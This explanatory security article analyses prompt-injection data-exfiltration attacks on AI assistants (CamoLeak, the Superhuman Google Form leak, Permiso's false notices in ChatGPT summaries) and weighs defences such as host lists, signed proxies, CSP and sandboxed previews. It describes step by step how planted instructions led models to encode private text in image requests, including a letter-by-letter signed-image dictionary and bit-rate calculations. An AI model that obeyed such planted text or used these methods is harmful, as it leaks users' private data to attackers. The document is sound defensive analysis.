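| A model that never obeys outside documents | Yes | No, because the text arrived as the user's own request |
| A host list without any server that fetches outside addresses | Yes, except for the version with a link | Yes |
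| No images with addresses that the model wrote, enforced before the page parses any HTML | Yes, except for the version with a link | Yes |

The first three repairs would each have removed something that Aim's researchers happened to use. The fourth is the kind of redesign that Gruss recommended, a clearer separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. It would stop many attacks, but it depends on the product distinguishing the two correctly, and in SearchLeak the product failed to do so before the model read anything. The last two repairs work on both attacks because they restrict how data leaves, regardless of how the instructions arrived.

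A deterministic defence guarantees only what its rule covers. Copilot's browser rule limited which hosts the page could load images from, and no attack made the browser break it. But Microsoft needed to guarantee that private text would not reach an outsider. The host list does that only if no server on it forwards what it receives, and no browser can enforce this. Varonis therefore advises companies to review their lists and to treat any host that fetches user-supplied addresses as a route through which data could leak.

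Such a review is harder than it sounds. Teams needs a fetching feature to show link previews, and Bing needs one to search by picture. The people who build these features may not know that Copilot's policy allows requests to their servers. An entry that begins with a star also covers services that don't exist yet, so another team could reopen the route by launching a new feature, without anyone changing Copilot or its policy.

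Google took the other approach with its Gemini assistant, whose sanitiser identifies images with outside addresses and doesn't render them, according to a Google statement quoted by the security company Checkmarx. The rule applies however the model came to write the image. But developers using this rule still have to decide which addresses count as outside. If Microsoft had used it and exempted its own sites, the Teams and Bing images would both have passed. A company that wants to keep showing images can instead accept only image addresses that its own server has signed, as GitHub does.

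Fixing individual steps in an attack chain is still worthwhile, because it makes the next attack harder to build. Aim needed three months of research to build its chain. SearchLeak, unlike EchoLeak, required the victim to click a link. This may partly reflect Microsoft's fixes, though Varonis may just have started from the method it already had. The Next Web concludes that each new attack on Copilot got past protections that the previous fix should have established, but nobody outside Microsoft can confirm this without knowing what the fixes were.

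Other researchers kept finding ways to get data out. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a separate attack chain that Johann Rehberger built against Microsoft 365 Copilot between the two disclosures. It sent data out through a feature that previews HTML. Microsoft has patched that as well, and GCVE's March 2026 record, *CVE-2026-24299*, lists no known exploitation.

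## Image host lists at Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot Chat and Superhuman

Microsoft relied on host lists two years before EchoLeak, and its first one worked. Johann Rehberger reported his image attack on Bing Chat on April 8, 2023, and Microsoft told him on June 15 that it had fixed the problem.

Rehberger's old attacks no longer worked. According to Embrace The Red, Bing Chat's page now had a content security policy that allowed images from only four hosts, all part of `bing.com`. The chatbot still needed some outside images, such as pictures it had generated. Rehberger credited the policy with at least part of the fix, since he couldn't see what else Microsoft had changed. His later Embrace The Red post, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, dates the policy to May 2023, so Microsoft may have introduced it some weeks before telling him.

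Rehberger had reported the same flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI, which added its first protection only in December 2023.

Google also used a host list for its chatbot Bard, but it soon failed. Willison explains in *Hacking Google Bard* that the list allowed images from any subdomain of `google.com`, including one that runs Apps Script, a service on which anyone can publish a small program. An attacker could share a document with the user and plant instructions in it that made Bard send private text to the attacker's program on Google's server.

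### How GitHub shortened its list

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, faced this problem before its site had chatbots. GitHub (2017) describes hiring the security company Cure53 to find out what an attacker could do after inserting markup into a GitHub page. At the time, a common trick was to insert an image tag with an unclosed quotation mark. The browser treats everything up to the next quotation mark on the page as part of the image's address, so the address includes any secrets in between.

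At the time, GitHub's list allowed two outside services that Cure53 could misuse, Google Analytics and Gravatar. Google Analytics, which website owners use to count visitors, records text sent in an image's address, so an attacker could open an account and read the stolen text there. Gravatar, which supplies profile pictures, accepted the address of a substitute picture and fetched that picture through its own proxy, much as Teams did years later in EchoLeak.

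GitHub removed both from the list but kept using them. Its pages began reporting to Google Analytics through background requests instead of images, and it began serving Gravatar's pictures through its own image proxy, Camo, a server that fetches outside images for a site's pages. GitHub was already using Camo for images in comments and other Markdown, partly because it hides viewers' browser details from whoever hosts the picture.

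Unlike the proxies at Gravatar and Teams, Camo doesn't fetch every address it receives. When someone posts an outside image, GitHub's server replaces its address with a Camo address, which contains the original in encoded form and a signature. The signature is an HMAC, a code calculated from the original address and a secret key. Camo repeats the calculation and fetches the image only if the codes match. If an attacker adds a stolen password to the original address, the signature no longer matches, and the attacker can't calculate a new one without GitHub's key.

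GitHub concluded that an attacker could use a Camo address only if they knew the whole address beforehand. Someone trying to steal a secret doesn't know it, so they can't get GitHub to sign an address that contains it. That reasoning was sound for the attacks Cure53 had tried, in which the attacker's markup was the same whatever the secret was.

### A dictionary of signed images

In June 2025 Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, found a way to get private data through Camo using only addresses that GitHub had already signed. His account, *CamoLeak*, describes the attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant on GitHub's site that answers questions about code.

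Mayraz put his instructions in a hidden comment in the description of a GitHub pull request, a proposed change to a project that other people can review. The notification sent to the project's owner doesn't show such comments either. When another user asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request, the model read the comment and followed the instructions. Copilot has the permissions of the user who asks, so it could open private projects that Mayraz couldn't.

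He first had the model put private code into a link, which leaked the code when the user clicked. An image would not need a click, but GitHub's policy blocked images from his server, and the model couldn't sign a Camo address. His solution worked like this:

1. The attacker prepares a separate image address for every letter and symbol, all on their own server.
2. GitHub's public programming interface converts these to Camo addresses and signs them, as it would for any user's Markdown.
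3. The attacker puts the signed addresses in the hidden comment, as a dictionary, and asks the model to spell out private text in images.
4. The victim's browser requests the images from Camo, which the policy allows.
5. Camo checks each signature, finds it valid, and fetches the image from the attacker's server.
6. The attacker reads the private text from the sequence of requests.

The images were single transparent pixels, so the user couldn't see the message. Mayraz had the model add a random number to the end of each Camo address so that the browser wouldn't reuse a stored copy when a letter repeated. The number didn't invalidate the signature, which covers only the original address.

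A signature shows that GitHub converted an address at some point, but it doesn't restrict who uses signed addresses afterwards or in what order. This hardly matters with fixed markup, because the order of the images is fixed too and can't reveal anything the attacker didn't know. But a model can read the secret first and then choose which images to write. The attacker knew every address beforehand, as GitHub had assumed, but the model's choice of images and their order can still reveal the secret.

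Mayraz used the method to read the description of an undisclosed vulnerability in a private project. He also had Copilot search a victim's code for the term "AWS_KEY", a likely label for a password to Amazon's cloud services, and send him the result. Legit Security gives the flaw a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

GitHub told Mayraz on August 14, 2025 that it had fixed the problem. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, GitHub said that Camo could no longer be used to leak sensitive user information. Legit Security says the fix was to turn off images in Copilot Chat altogether. The details became public on October 8, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The database classes the case as one in which harm occurred, but it cites proof-of-concept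 attacks as evidence, and the only leaks Mayraz describes are from his own tests.

### How many images a secret needs

The amount of data each request leaks depends on how many addresses the model can choose from. A choice among *N* addresses carries log₂ *N* bits, so with 64 signed addresses each request carries 6 bits. Leaking a 128-bit secret, a common size for a cryptographic key, takes 22 requests, because 21 carry only 126 bits.

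The table gives the minimum number of requests for that key and for a six-digit login code.

| Signed addresses | Bits per request | Requests for a 128-bit secret | Requests for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 128 | 20 |
| 16 | 4 | 32 | 5 |
| 64 | 6 | 22 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 13 | 2 |

These figures assume that the model makes no mistakes, that the requests arrive in order and that the secret is encoded as compactly as possible. Keys often appear in code as hexadecimal digits, each worth 4 bits. A model that copies one digit per image would need 32 requests for a 128-bit key, however many addresses it could use.

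A larger dictionary soon stops being worthwhile. Expanding it from 64 addresses to 1,024 saves nine requests but makes the planted text 16 times as long. The Camo address in GitHub's 2017 example is about 200 characters long, so 64 like it would need about 13,000 characters, which is already a lot for a hidden comment.

The method is therefore well suited to stealing keys and short messages but not large amounts of code. At 6 bits per request, even a 1,000-byte file would need 1,334 images. Limiting the number of images in a reply would make stealing a file impractical, but four images would still be enough to steal a login code.

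### A form on an allowed Google host

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had a list of allowed image hosts but no signing proxy. One of the hosts was `docs.google.com`, which also serves Google Forms. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published by the AI security company PromptArmor on January 12, 2026, describes how an attacker could use a Google Form to collect a user's emails.

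A link to a Google form can contain an answer and submit it when opened, without the user pressing a button. A browser sends the same kind of request to open a link as it does to load an image, so the answer is also submitted when the link is used as an image's address. The form records the data even though Google's server doesn't return an image.

The attacker made a form and sent the victim an email containing instructions for the assistant. The victim didn't have to open the email, because the assistant retrieved it along with the others when the victim asked for a summary of recent mail. In the instructions, the attacker claimed that the victim had to be offered a form for feedback on the search results. The model put the contents of the other emails into the form's link and wrote the link as a Markdown image. When the browser requested the image, it submitted those contents to the form,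 and the attacker could read them in the responses.

PromptArmor extracted the full text of several emails in one reply, including financial, legal and medical information. In another test, a single reply leaked parts of more than 40 emails. CamoLeak would have needed thousands of images to leak this much, because it could only choose among fixed addresses, whereas Superhuman's browser would accept any address on Google's host.

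The attack also differs from EchoLeak and SearchLeak, in which a Microsoft server forwarded the data to the attacker. Here Google's server stored the data, and the attacker was an ordinary Google customer with a place on an allowed host where other people could leave text. Cure53 had used Google Analytics in the same way nine years earlier. Anyone reviewing a host list therefore has to look for services that store data for the public as well as services that fetch URLs.

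Superhuman received the report on a Friday night in December 2025 and disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday. It deployed its first permanent fix a day later and others in the weeks after. Some of the problems didn't depend on the image host list. In Superhuman Go, a related assistant that reads web pages and connects to services such as Gmail, an image could leak data directly to the attacker's domain. The email program's assistant could also open any web address itself when searching for information, and a browser policy doesn't cover such requests.

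PromptArmor later used a Google form to attack OpenAI's Codex, an agent that started as a programming tool but could by then also sort a user's email. According to *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*, PromptArmor reported the flaw on April 21, 2026, more than three months after publishing the Superhuman attack. OpenAI has since fixed it.

### What each remedy costs the user

Shortening the list is the remedy that disrupts users least. GitHub's users could still see profile pictures after it removed Gravatar, because GitHub supplied them another way. Superhuman's users would probably not have missed images from `docs.google.com` either. But a company has to keep checking the hosts that remain, including whether it still controls them. Willison describes a 2025 attack on Salesforce's assistant Agentforce, whose list contained a domain with an expired registration. Researchers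 at Noma Security bought the domain and received customer data on it, although nobody had changed the list. Salesforce corrected its list and added a separate check on the addresses its agent could write.

GitHub stopped CamoLeak by turning off images in the chat. Shortening its list of image hosts would have worked only if it removed Camo, which the rest of the site needed. Turning off images ends every leak through them, including those nobody has discovered yet, and doesn't require anyone to judge which hosts or addresses are safe. Users lose screenshots and diagrams in answers, which is a modest loss in an assistant that mostly explains code but would be a serious one in a product for planning holidays or choosing furniture. Willison reports in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that an earlier fix to Copilot Chat in the VS Code editor blocked only images from untrusted domains.

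OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a stricter, optional setting under which ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary replies or retrieve them from the web, though users can still upload and generate pictures. The setting also limits browsing to stored copies of pages and disables features such as deep research. OpenAI recommends it for people who handle sensitive data and says that most others don't need it. Users can turn it off for a single chat, which is convenient but means the protection may be off during an attack.

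For everyone else, OpenAI tries to allow images while refusing addresses that the model has composed. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses that it finds on the public web, and ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if that exact address is in the crawler's index. An address containing a user's private email won't be there, because nobody has published it. If an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the product may show the user what it would send and ask for confirmation.

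OpenAI gives two reasons for preferring this to a list of trusted sites. One is that a trusted site may redirect a request elsewhere, which is a problem for software that checks only the original address, but not for a browser enforcing a content security policy. The other is that a short list produces many false alarms, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them. OpenAI's rule also produces warnings, for example when the crawler hasn't yet found a harmless new page, but it can cover far more of the web than a list that someone has to maintain.

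The rule has the same gap as GitHub's signatures. Rehberger points out, and OpenAI acknowledges in its paper, that an attacker can assign a letter to each of several addresses already in the index. The owner of a large blog probably has 36 indexed pages, enough for the alphabet and the digits. Because addresses must match exactly, the attacker can't add random numbers to them as Mayraz did, so stored copies would interfere. Requests may also arrive out of order. Rehberger suggests that agents also refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. That would make spelling harder, but 128 addresses could still carry 128 bits if the model converted the secret to ones and zeros and visited only the addresses whose bit was one. The attacker could then read the secret from which addresses were visited, in any order.

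Anthropic's assistant Claude had a similar flaw in a tool that fetches web pages rather than images. The tool blocked addresses that the model had composed, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how Ayush Paul built a site that asked AI assistants to find their user's profile by clicking through the alphabet. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following one link after another. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow links from fetched pages. This stops the model from choosing among an attacker's links, but it also means the tool can't browse from one page to the next.

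The following table compares the remedies, assuming that the company applies each one throughout the product.

| Remedy | CamoLeak | Superhuman's form | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter host list | Doesn't stop it while Camo is on the list | Stops it | Little, if the company supplies the missing images itself |
| No images in replies | Stops it | Stops it | All pictures in answers |
| Only addresses in a public index | Makes it harder, because the attacker must get each address into the index first | Stops it | Some new or obscure pictures, and time spent on warnings |

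That assumption doesn't always hold. A web address containing someone's emails can't have been in OpenAI's public index, yet Codex requested one three months after OpenAI had described the rule. Rehberger had warned in his comments on OpenAI's paper that a company may have a good protection that some of its developers don't know about or don't use. None of the three remedies stops a user from clicking a link, so the version of Mayraz's attack that used a link would need a separate defence.

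### What GitHub pays researchers to find

GitHub's bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. A Copilot report earns nothing if it shows only that untrusted text can influence what Copilot writes. It may earn a reward if the influence leads to something more concrete, such as access to another project's data or an action that skips a required confirmation. CamoLeak would meet this test because it took data out of private projects. Mayraz's first discovery, that a hidden comment could make another user's Copilot print a word, would not. His demonstration that the comment could make Copilot recommend a malicious software package would not meet it on its own either, because the user would still have to accept the suggestion, and the rules leave that decision to the user.

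There is a good practical case for this rule. It is well known in the field that planted text can steer a model, and another example gives GitHub nothing it can repair. Reports also take time to read, and GitHub (2026) said when it announced changes to the programme in July that the queue was growing. Paying for impact directs researchers toward flaws that engineers can fix, such as the route through Camo. GitHub's rule is also more generous than Google's was in November 2025 for its programming tool Antigravity. As Willison reports, Rehberger had drawn attention to a page on which Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue it was working to fix, so even a complete attack earned no reward.

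GitHub also defends its position on principle, arguing in its May 2026 post *Raising the bar* that when someone asks an AI tool to analyse untrusted content, "the security boundary is the user's decision to trust that content". This is harder to accept, because reviewing strangers' pull requests is a normal part of running a public project, and asking for an explanation of one is a way to find out whether to trust it. In Mayraz's attack, the user couldn't have judged the instructions because GitHub's page hid them.

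The rule may also cause GitHub to miss some early warnings. Mayraz's first finding would earn nothing today, and getting from it to the dictionary of images took much more thought. A researcher who stops partway has little reason to report what they have, even if GitHub's engineers, who know their own servers, could have worked out the rest. GitHub could keep the payment rule but accept such reports without a reward when they reveal a new place to hide instructions. The hidden comment was one such place, and GitHub could have kept hidden comments out of the model's context without solving prompt injection.

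## Links, QR codes and false notices in ChatGPT's page summaries

In April 2026 the security company Permiso told OpenAI that the author of a web page could plant text that made ChatGPT end its summary of the page with a false security notice and a link. In the published tests, no script ran and no private text left the conversation. Most of the possible harm depends on whether the user believes the notice.

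### What Permiso's pages added to the answer

Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes tests in Firefox, where a user can send the page they are reading to ChatGPT for a summary. The researchers added a few lines to a README, the introductory page of a software project on GitHub. They worded the lines as a formatting rule that left space for a real summary, followed by a prewritten account notice. ChatGPT summarized the project and then told the user that their account had a new device in Pristina, Kosovo. A link below the summary led to a site the researchers had chosen.

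In other versions, the notice contained an image instead of a link. One image was a QR code stored in Amazon's cloud. Another had a shortened address that redirected the request to a server where the researchers could log it. The attack also worked with an ordinary page on the researchers' own site, so the problem isn't specific to GitHub. Permiso doesn't blame Firefox, since the browser only hands over the page's content. The post gives no success rate.

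For each effect, the table shows what the user must do after asking for the summary and how the two earlier example policies would treat the effect. Permiso doesn't describe the policy that ChatGPT's own page uses.

| What ChatGPT displayed | What the user has to do | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image on an outside server | Nothing | Allows it | Stops it |
| A link to an outside site | Click it | Allows it | Allows it |
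| A QR code, as an image on an outside server | Scan it with a phone | Allows it | Stops the image |
| A false security notice | Believe it | Allows it | Allows it |

The image request gave the researchers the requesting device's network address, some details of its browser and the exact time. An attacker who sent the page to only one person could confirm that this person had summarized it, which might help in preparing another attack. Unlike the image in the Bing Chat attack, this one had a fixed URL, so the request carried nothing from the conversation.

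Permiso doesn't explain why its images passed OpenAI's check for addresses that are already public. OpenAI's crawler may have found those addresses in the README. Johann Rehberger suggests another possibility on Embrace The Red, where he writes that, as far as he knows, ChatGPT treats an address in the user's own message as safe for that chat. If Firefox sends the page's text as part of the user's message, ChatGPT may also treat the attacker's addresses as safe. Either way, the images don't contradict OpenAI's main promise that ChatGPT won't quietly leak a user's data inside an address.

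A user has to click a link in ChatGPT's page before it can leak data, but PromptArmor warns that chat apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch links automatically to build previews. If a user talks to an AI agent through one of these apps, a link with private text in its address can leak that text as soon as the agent's message arrives.

### How OpenAI responded

Permiso submitted its report on April 29 through Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws. OpenAI answered a day later that it couldn't reproduce the problem from the details provided. On May 1 Permiso sent a fuller report, whose title no longer mentioned cross-site scripting. The reviewers marked the new report "Not Applicable" and later reclassified it as a duplicate of an earlier report.

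On May 7, Permiso asked to discuss the impact further, and on May 29 it published its research. Its timeline records no fix. The duplicate label suggests that OpenAI already knew about the problem, but doesn't show whether it intended to change anything.

### Why a content security policy has little effect

Neither policy stops a user from following a link, and the page it opens has its own policy or none. If Policy B stops a fake login form in the answer from sending a password, the attacker can put the same form on their own site and link to it.

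A QR code takes the victim to a second device, where the chat page's policy doesn't apply. Policy B would block a QR code that the page loads from an outside server, but an attacker could try to have the model draw the code's grid of dark and light squares with text characters. Permiso points out that scanning a code also avoids protections on the desktop, such as a company's blocklist or a password manager that recognizes the wrong site. Phones can have similar protections, and many phone cameras show at least the site's name before opening it, but an employee's own phone may lack the company's filters.

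The false notice is ordinary text, and ChatGPT displays it in the same style as the rest of its answer, without marking which parts came from the web page. Many people have learned to distrust a security warning in a stranger's email, but the same warning in ChatGPT's answer looks as though it came from OpenAI.

### The navigation directive that never shipped

CSP nearly gained a rule for links. In *Intent to implement and ship*, the Chromium developer Paicu (2018) announced a plan to add a `navigate-to` directive to Chrome. It would have limited where a page could send the user, whether through a link, a form or a script. Google's advertising teams were interested because it could ensure that an advert led only to the intended page. No other major browser maker had taken a public position, but Chrome's reviewers approved the plan. One of them expected other browsers to follow if a large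 advertising network used the feature. A few days after announcing the plan, Paicu said the directive was in the CSP specification.

Two researchers at Chalmers University of Technology, Eriksson and Sabelfeld (2020), in *AutoNav*, then showed that `navigate-to` created new leaks, even for sites that didn't use it. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a visitor to their site is logged in to Facebook:

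1. The attacker's page sends the visitor to Facebook's settings page.
2. Facebook redirects the visitor to its login page if they are logged out, and otherwise shows the settings.
3. The attacker's policy permits only one of these two addresses.
4. The attacker sees whether the browser blocked the navigation, and so learns whether the visitor was logged in.

The directive could also help an attacker send data out. One option let a page permit any redirects as long as the final address was on the list. The browser then had to send the request to find out where the redirects ended, so any data in the requested address had left before the browser could block anything. In Chrome's experimental version, an injected script kept running after the browser blocked the request and could send more data.

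The list was also hard to write. Eriksson and Sabelfeld built a tool that crawled 80 pages of each site and wrote a policy from the links it found. On only 42% of the sites did the policy cover every link on 20 further pages. A chat assistant's links are even harder to predict, because they depend on what users ask.

The directive had been removed from the specification by the end of September 2022, and according to Mozilla no browser ever shipped it. A developer wrote in WebKit Bugzilla, the bug tracker for Safari's engine, that it was removed because it lacked support beyond Chrome's experimental version, and that Chrome's developers "wanted it gone too". CentralCSP's *navigate-to*, a reference page for developers, gives the more technical reason that the working group never settled how to handle redirects and navigation between origins. A site can still put `navigate-to` in its policy,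 but browsers will ignore it.

Google has since returned to the problem with a header separate from CSP. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) explains that the header lists every address a page may contact for any purpose, including navigation. In the current draft, the browser blocks redirects by default, which avoids some of the old difficulties. Chrome 152 introduced the feature in August 2026, according to Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026). Chromestatus's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) records that in March neither Firefox nor Safari had indicated whether it would follow. The draft, *Connection Allowlists* by Google's Mike West, is not on W3C's standards track.

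An allowlist could suit a bank whose assistant only needs to link to the bank's own pages. ChatGPT's users expect links to the whole web, so OpenAI would have to permit nearly every address or give up outside links. WICG's explainer, *Connection Allowlists*, acknowledges that destinations can be hard to predict when a user logs in or pays through another site. The header also wouldn't affect a false notice or QR code already displayed on the page.

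### Removing or labelling links

A company can also control links in its own product before the answer reaches the page, most simply by removing them. Users lose little when a page summary has no links, because they already have the original page open and can follow its links there. They lose much more when an answer based on a web search has none, because they need the links to check the sources. The filter also has to recognize every notation that the renderer accepts, which Microsoft's filter in Copilot failed to do.

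Removing links leaves the false notice in place. An attacker can replace the link with a web address for the user to copy or a telephone number to call.

Permiso's Andi Ahmeti recommended a less drastic approach in an interview with TechNadu. Products would display links from a summarized page differently from the assistant's own links, stop fetching outside images automatically and treat QR codes as web addresses. Users would lose some pictures and have to learn what the link labels mean.

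A product can compare the addresses in an answer with those on the summarized page and label any that match. It can't reliably trace sentences this way, because the model may reword them. OpenAI could make false security notices less confusing by showing real ones only outside the conversation and telling users that any notice inside an answer is not from OpenAI.

### Asking before a link opens

OpenAI asks users to approve some links before opening them. A warning shows the address and lets the user copy or open it. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of someone in London who asks where to buy a car. ChatGPT might offer a link to a car site with "London" in the address. The link is useful, but opening it also reveals to the site where the user lives. Blocking every link that contains personal information would block some that users want.

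The drawback is the interruption, and people often approve things they shouldn't. Willison reproduces a chart from a controlled study of 1,053 developers who were paid to take part, in which human review caught only 13.6% of harmful actions and an automated check caught 89%. Approving an agent's actions is a different task from judging a link, so the percentage may not apply here.

Showing a link's full address helps only if the address reveals where the link leads, which Permiso's shortened address didn't. *A fake ChatGPT billing email is after your OpenAI password* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real phishing email from September 2026 in which a Google link led to a copy of OpenAI's login page. A reader who checked the link would have seen a Google address. A product could follow the redirects and show the final address, but it would then contact the attacker's server before the user had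 agreed to anything.

### Checking whether an address was already public

OpenAI decides when to ask the user by checking whether an address is in its index of public addresses. This is a good test for leaks but a weak test for phishing, because a fake login page can also be public. Once the crawler has recorded that page, ChatGPT has no reason under this rule to warn the user.

The check can flag the wrong site, because ChatGPT asks for confirmation before opening any link to a website that has asked OpenAI not to index it. A harmless site that opts out would therefore trigger a warning, while an indexed phishing page might not.

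OpenAI acknowledges that the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or that a site won't try to deceive the user. Users may still assume that a link without a warning is safe. A list of known phishing sites would address that risk more directly, although it would miss new ones.

### What has happened outside the tests

Permiso demonstrated its attack on its own test pages and reported no victims. The Hacker News (2026), which calls the scenario hypothetical, also describes two related findings by researchers. In March, Permiso had shown that an email could influence Microsoft Copilot's summary of it. In BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in AI agent, hidden instructions in an article could produce a summary that tricked the user into approving an authorization step. BrowserOS's developers have fixed that flaw.

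According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attacks people develop against ChatGPT most often try to send secrets from a conversation to an outsider, and most of those OpenAI knows about fail because the model refuses. The post doesn't separate researchers' attempts from criminals'.

Criminals do exploit people's trust in ChatGPT, but the known cases use simpler methods. The fake bill arrived by ordinary email. In July 2026, ChatGPT ranked for the first time among the ten brands that phishers imitated most, according to figures from the security company Check Point reported in *ChatGPT Among Top 10 Most Impersonated Brands in Phishing Attacks* (Poireault, 2026).

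The closest real case to Permiso's research became public in September 2026. Palmer (2026) reports in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* that the security company Huntress found a campaign aimed at people who searched Google for ChatGPT. The attackers used ChatGPT's custom GPT feature, which lets people publish their own versions of the assistant, to create one called "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT site. Keverenge (2026) writes in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing* that it sent users to a fake security check with instructions to run a Windows command. The command could install malware with access to the victim's files, screen, webcam and microphone.

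As in Permiso's tests, the deception began on a page that users had good reason to trust. But the attackers had set up the assistant themselves, so they didn't need prompt injection.

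## Products that run model-written code on purpose

Unlike DeepSeek's chat and the bank's assistant, which ran scripts by mistake, some products run a model's code because users want them to. Someone might ask for a loan calculator and expect to try it beside the conversation, or ask an assistant in the browser to find out why a page is broken. Encoding the code as text would keep it from running, so the developers have to let it run and decide what it can access.

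A chat product can run model-written code in a preview that has access to very little. A browser agent, a model that reads and operates web pages in the user's browser, may run the code on pages where the user is logged in.

### What a preview frame withholds

A preview displays the model's HTML in a frame inside the chat page. Developers can limit what the code does through the frame's origin, its `sandbox` attribute and its own content security policy.

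If the frame has a different origin from the chat page, its scripts can't read the conversation, the chat page's local storage or responses from the chat's server. A subdomain of the chat site counts as a different origin but is a weaker choice than a separate domain, because scripts on any subdomain can read cookies set for the whole domain unless they are marked `HttpOnly`.

The `sandbox` attribute takes away abilities that an embedded page normally has. If the attribute is empty, the frame can't run scripts, submit forms, open windows or send the whole tab to another address. The browser also gives the frame an origin that matches no other, so the frame can't use local storage. Developers restore abilities with keywords, and a preview needs `allow-scripts` to run the model's code.

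Another keyword, `allow-same-origin`, lets the frame keep the origin of the server it came from. If that is the chat's own origin and the frame can also run scripts, a script can remove the frame's `sandbox` attribute and reload the frame without it. If the frame comes from a separate preview domain, it keeps only that domain's origin, but a script could still read whatever the user's other previews had stored there.

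A page that the frame loads from a server has its own CSP. If the chat page writes the HTML directly into the frame, the browser also applies the chat page's policy to the preview, and Policy A would block its inline scripts. A developer might then add `'unsafe-inline'` to the chat page's policy and remove the nonce to get previews working, which would expose the whole chat. Loading the preview from its own address lets the chat page keep its strict policy.

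The preview frame's CSP can be lax about scripts but should be strict about everything else. A planted instruction could make the model build a sales chart that also puts the user's customer list in the address of an outside image. The separate origin and the sandbox don't restrict outgoing requests, and the model has already put the list in the preview, so only the CSP can block the image.

The table shows the effect of each limit on its own.

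| What the preview's code tries to do | Separate origin | Sandbox with only `allow-scripts` | Frame's own CSP, with no outside hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a session token in the chat page's storage | Stops it | Stops it | Allows it |
| Send the whole tab to another site | May allow it | Stops it | Allows it |
| Put private text in the address of an outside image | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it |
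| Move the frame itself to an outside address that contains private text | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Display a fake login form | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

A frame can navigate itself to a new address, and its own policy can't prevent that because browsers never adopted the `navigate-to` directive. The chat page can stop the frame from loading an attacker's address by listing only the preview domain in its own `frame-src` directive.

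The `sandbox` attribute has no effect if someone opens the preview's address in a separate tab. To cover this case, the preview's server can send CSP's `sandbox` directive with the page.

### Whether CVE-2025-26210 is a flaw

The vulnerability record for DeepSeek's preview domain shows how hard it can be to tell a flaw from a feature. According to MITRE's description of CVE-2025-26210, "DeepSeek R1 through V3.1 allows XSS", as evidenced by JavaScript running on `run-html-chat.deepseeksvc.com`. The record is tagged "disputed", with a note that some third parties consider this intended behaviour.

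The domain's name supports what the third parties say, because it describes a service for running HTML and isn't part of `deepseek.com`, where the chat is. The same-origin policy separates the two, so a script on the preview domain couldn't directly read the session token that Johann Rehberger took from the chat page's storage. An XSS flaw gives an attacker little if the page has no private data and can't make changes to an account.

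The severity ratings suggest something much worse. A copy of MITRE's record kept by Croatia's computer emergency response team gives a score of 8.8 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. MITRE's entry earlier had a score of 9.8, which was based on the victim not having to do anything. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact "total" in an addition to MITRE's record.

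Those scores would fit a script that could take over a user's chat account, but the description doesn't mention access to an account or a conversation. CISA's rating could also mean that the script fully controlled the preview page, which preview code is supposed to do.

The more convincing reading is therefore that DeepSeek meant the domain to run scripts. To show a flaw, a researcher would have to get code in the preview to read or change something outside it, or to send private text to an outsider. The chat page might, for example, obey messages from the frame without checking them. Even if DeepSeek meant scripts to run, it could have neglected to restrict where they send data.

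CVELogic's *deepseek CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* includes CVE-2025-63872, published in December 2025 with a score of 6.1. It covers scripts in SVG images that DeepSeek V3.2 wrote. SVG images are written as markup and can contain scripts. A browser runs these scripts if a page inserts the SVG code directly, but not if the page loads the file as an ordinary image. The summary doesn't name the page where the script ran, so the severity is hard to judge.

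Both records list a model as the vulnerable product, not the web application that ran the code. A company that uses DeepSeek's models in its own software can't tell from these records whether its users are at risk.

### Artifacts and apps inside a chat

Claude's artifacts are documents, pages and small programs that Anthropic's model writes and the product displays beside the conversation. Anthropic has described running them in sandboxed frames, isolated from the main Claude page, with a CSP that limits what they can contact. Scripts in artifacts are therefore normal, and reporting one as XSS would be as unpersuasive as the DeepSeek record, but a way to send the conversation to an outside server would be worth reporting.

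Interactive apps inside chat products need more access. A travel company's app might show a map in the chat and fetch prices from the company's server, so a ban on outside connections would break it. MCP Apps, a shared specification for such apps, requires a web-based chat product to put the app's frame on a different origin from the chat page. The app's developer declares which hosts the app needs, and the chat product builds the frame's CSP from that list. If the developer declares none, the app can't connect to outside servers.

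The company that supplies these apps usually provides their code, and the model provides the data they display. An app that inserts this data as raw HTML can still have an ordinary XSS flaw inside its frame. The sandbox would protect the chat account, but the attacker could reach whatever the app can reach, including any service on the declared hosts that stores or forwards data. A long list of hosts would therefore recreate the problem Microsoft had with Teams and Bing.

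### An agent with a script tool

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model work in the user's own browser. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome* (2025), Max plan subscribers got the extension on November 24, 2025, after a three-month trial, and subscribers to the other paid plans got it on December 18.

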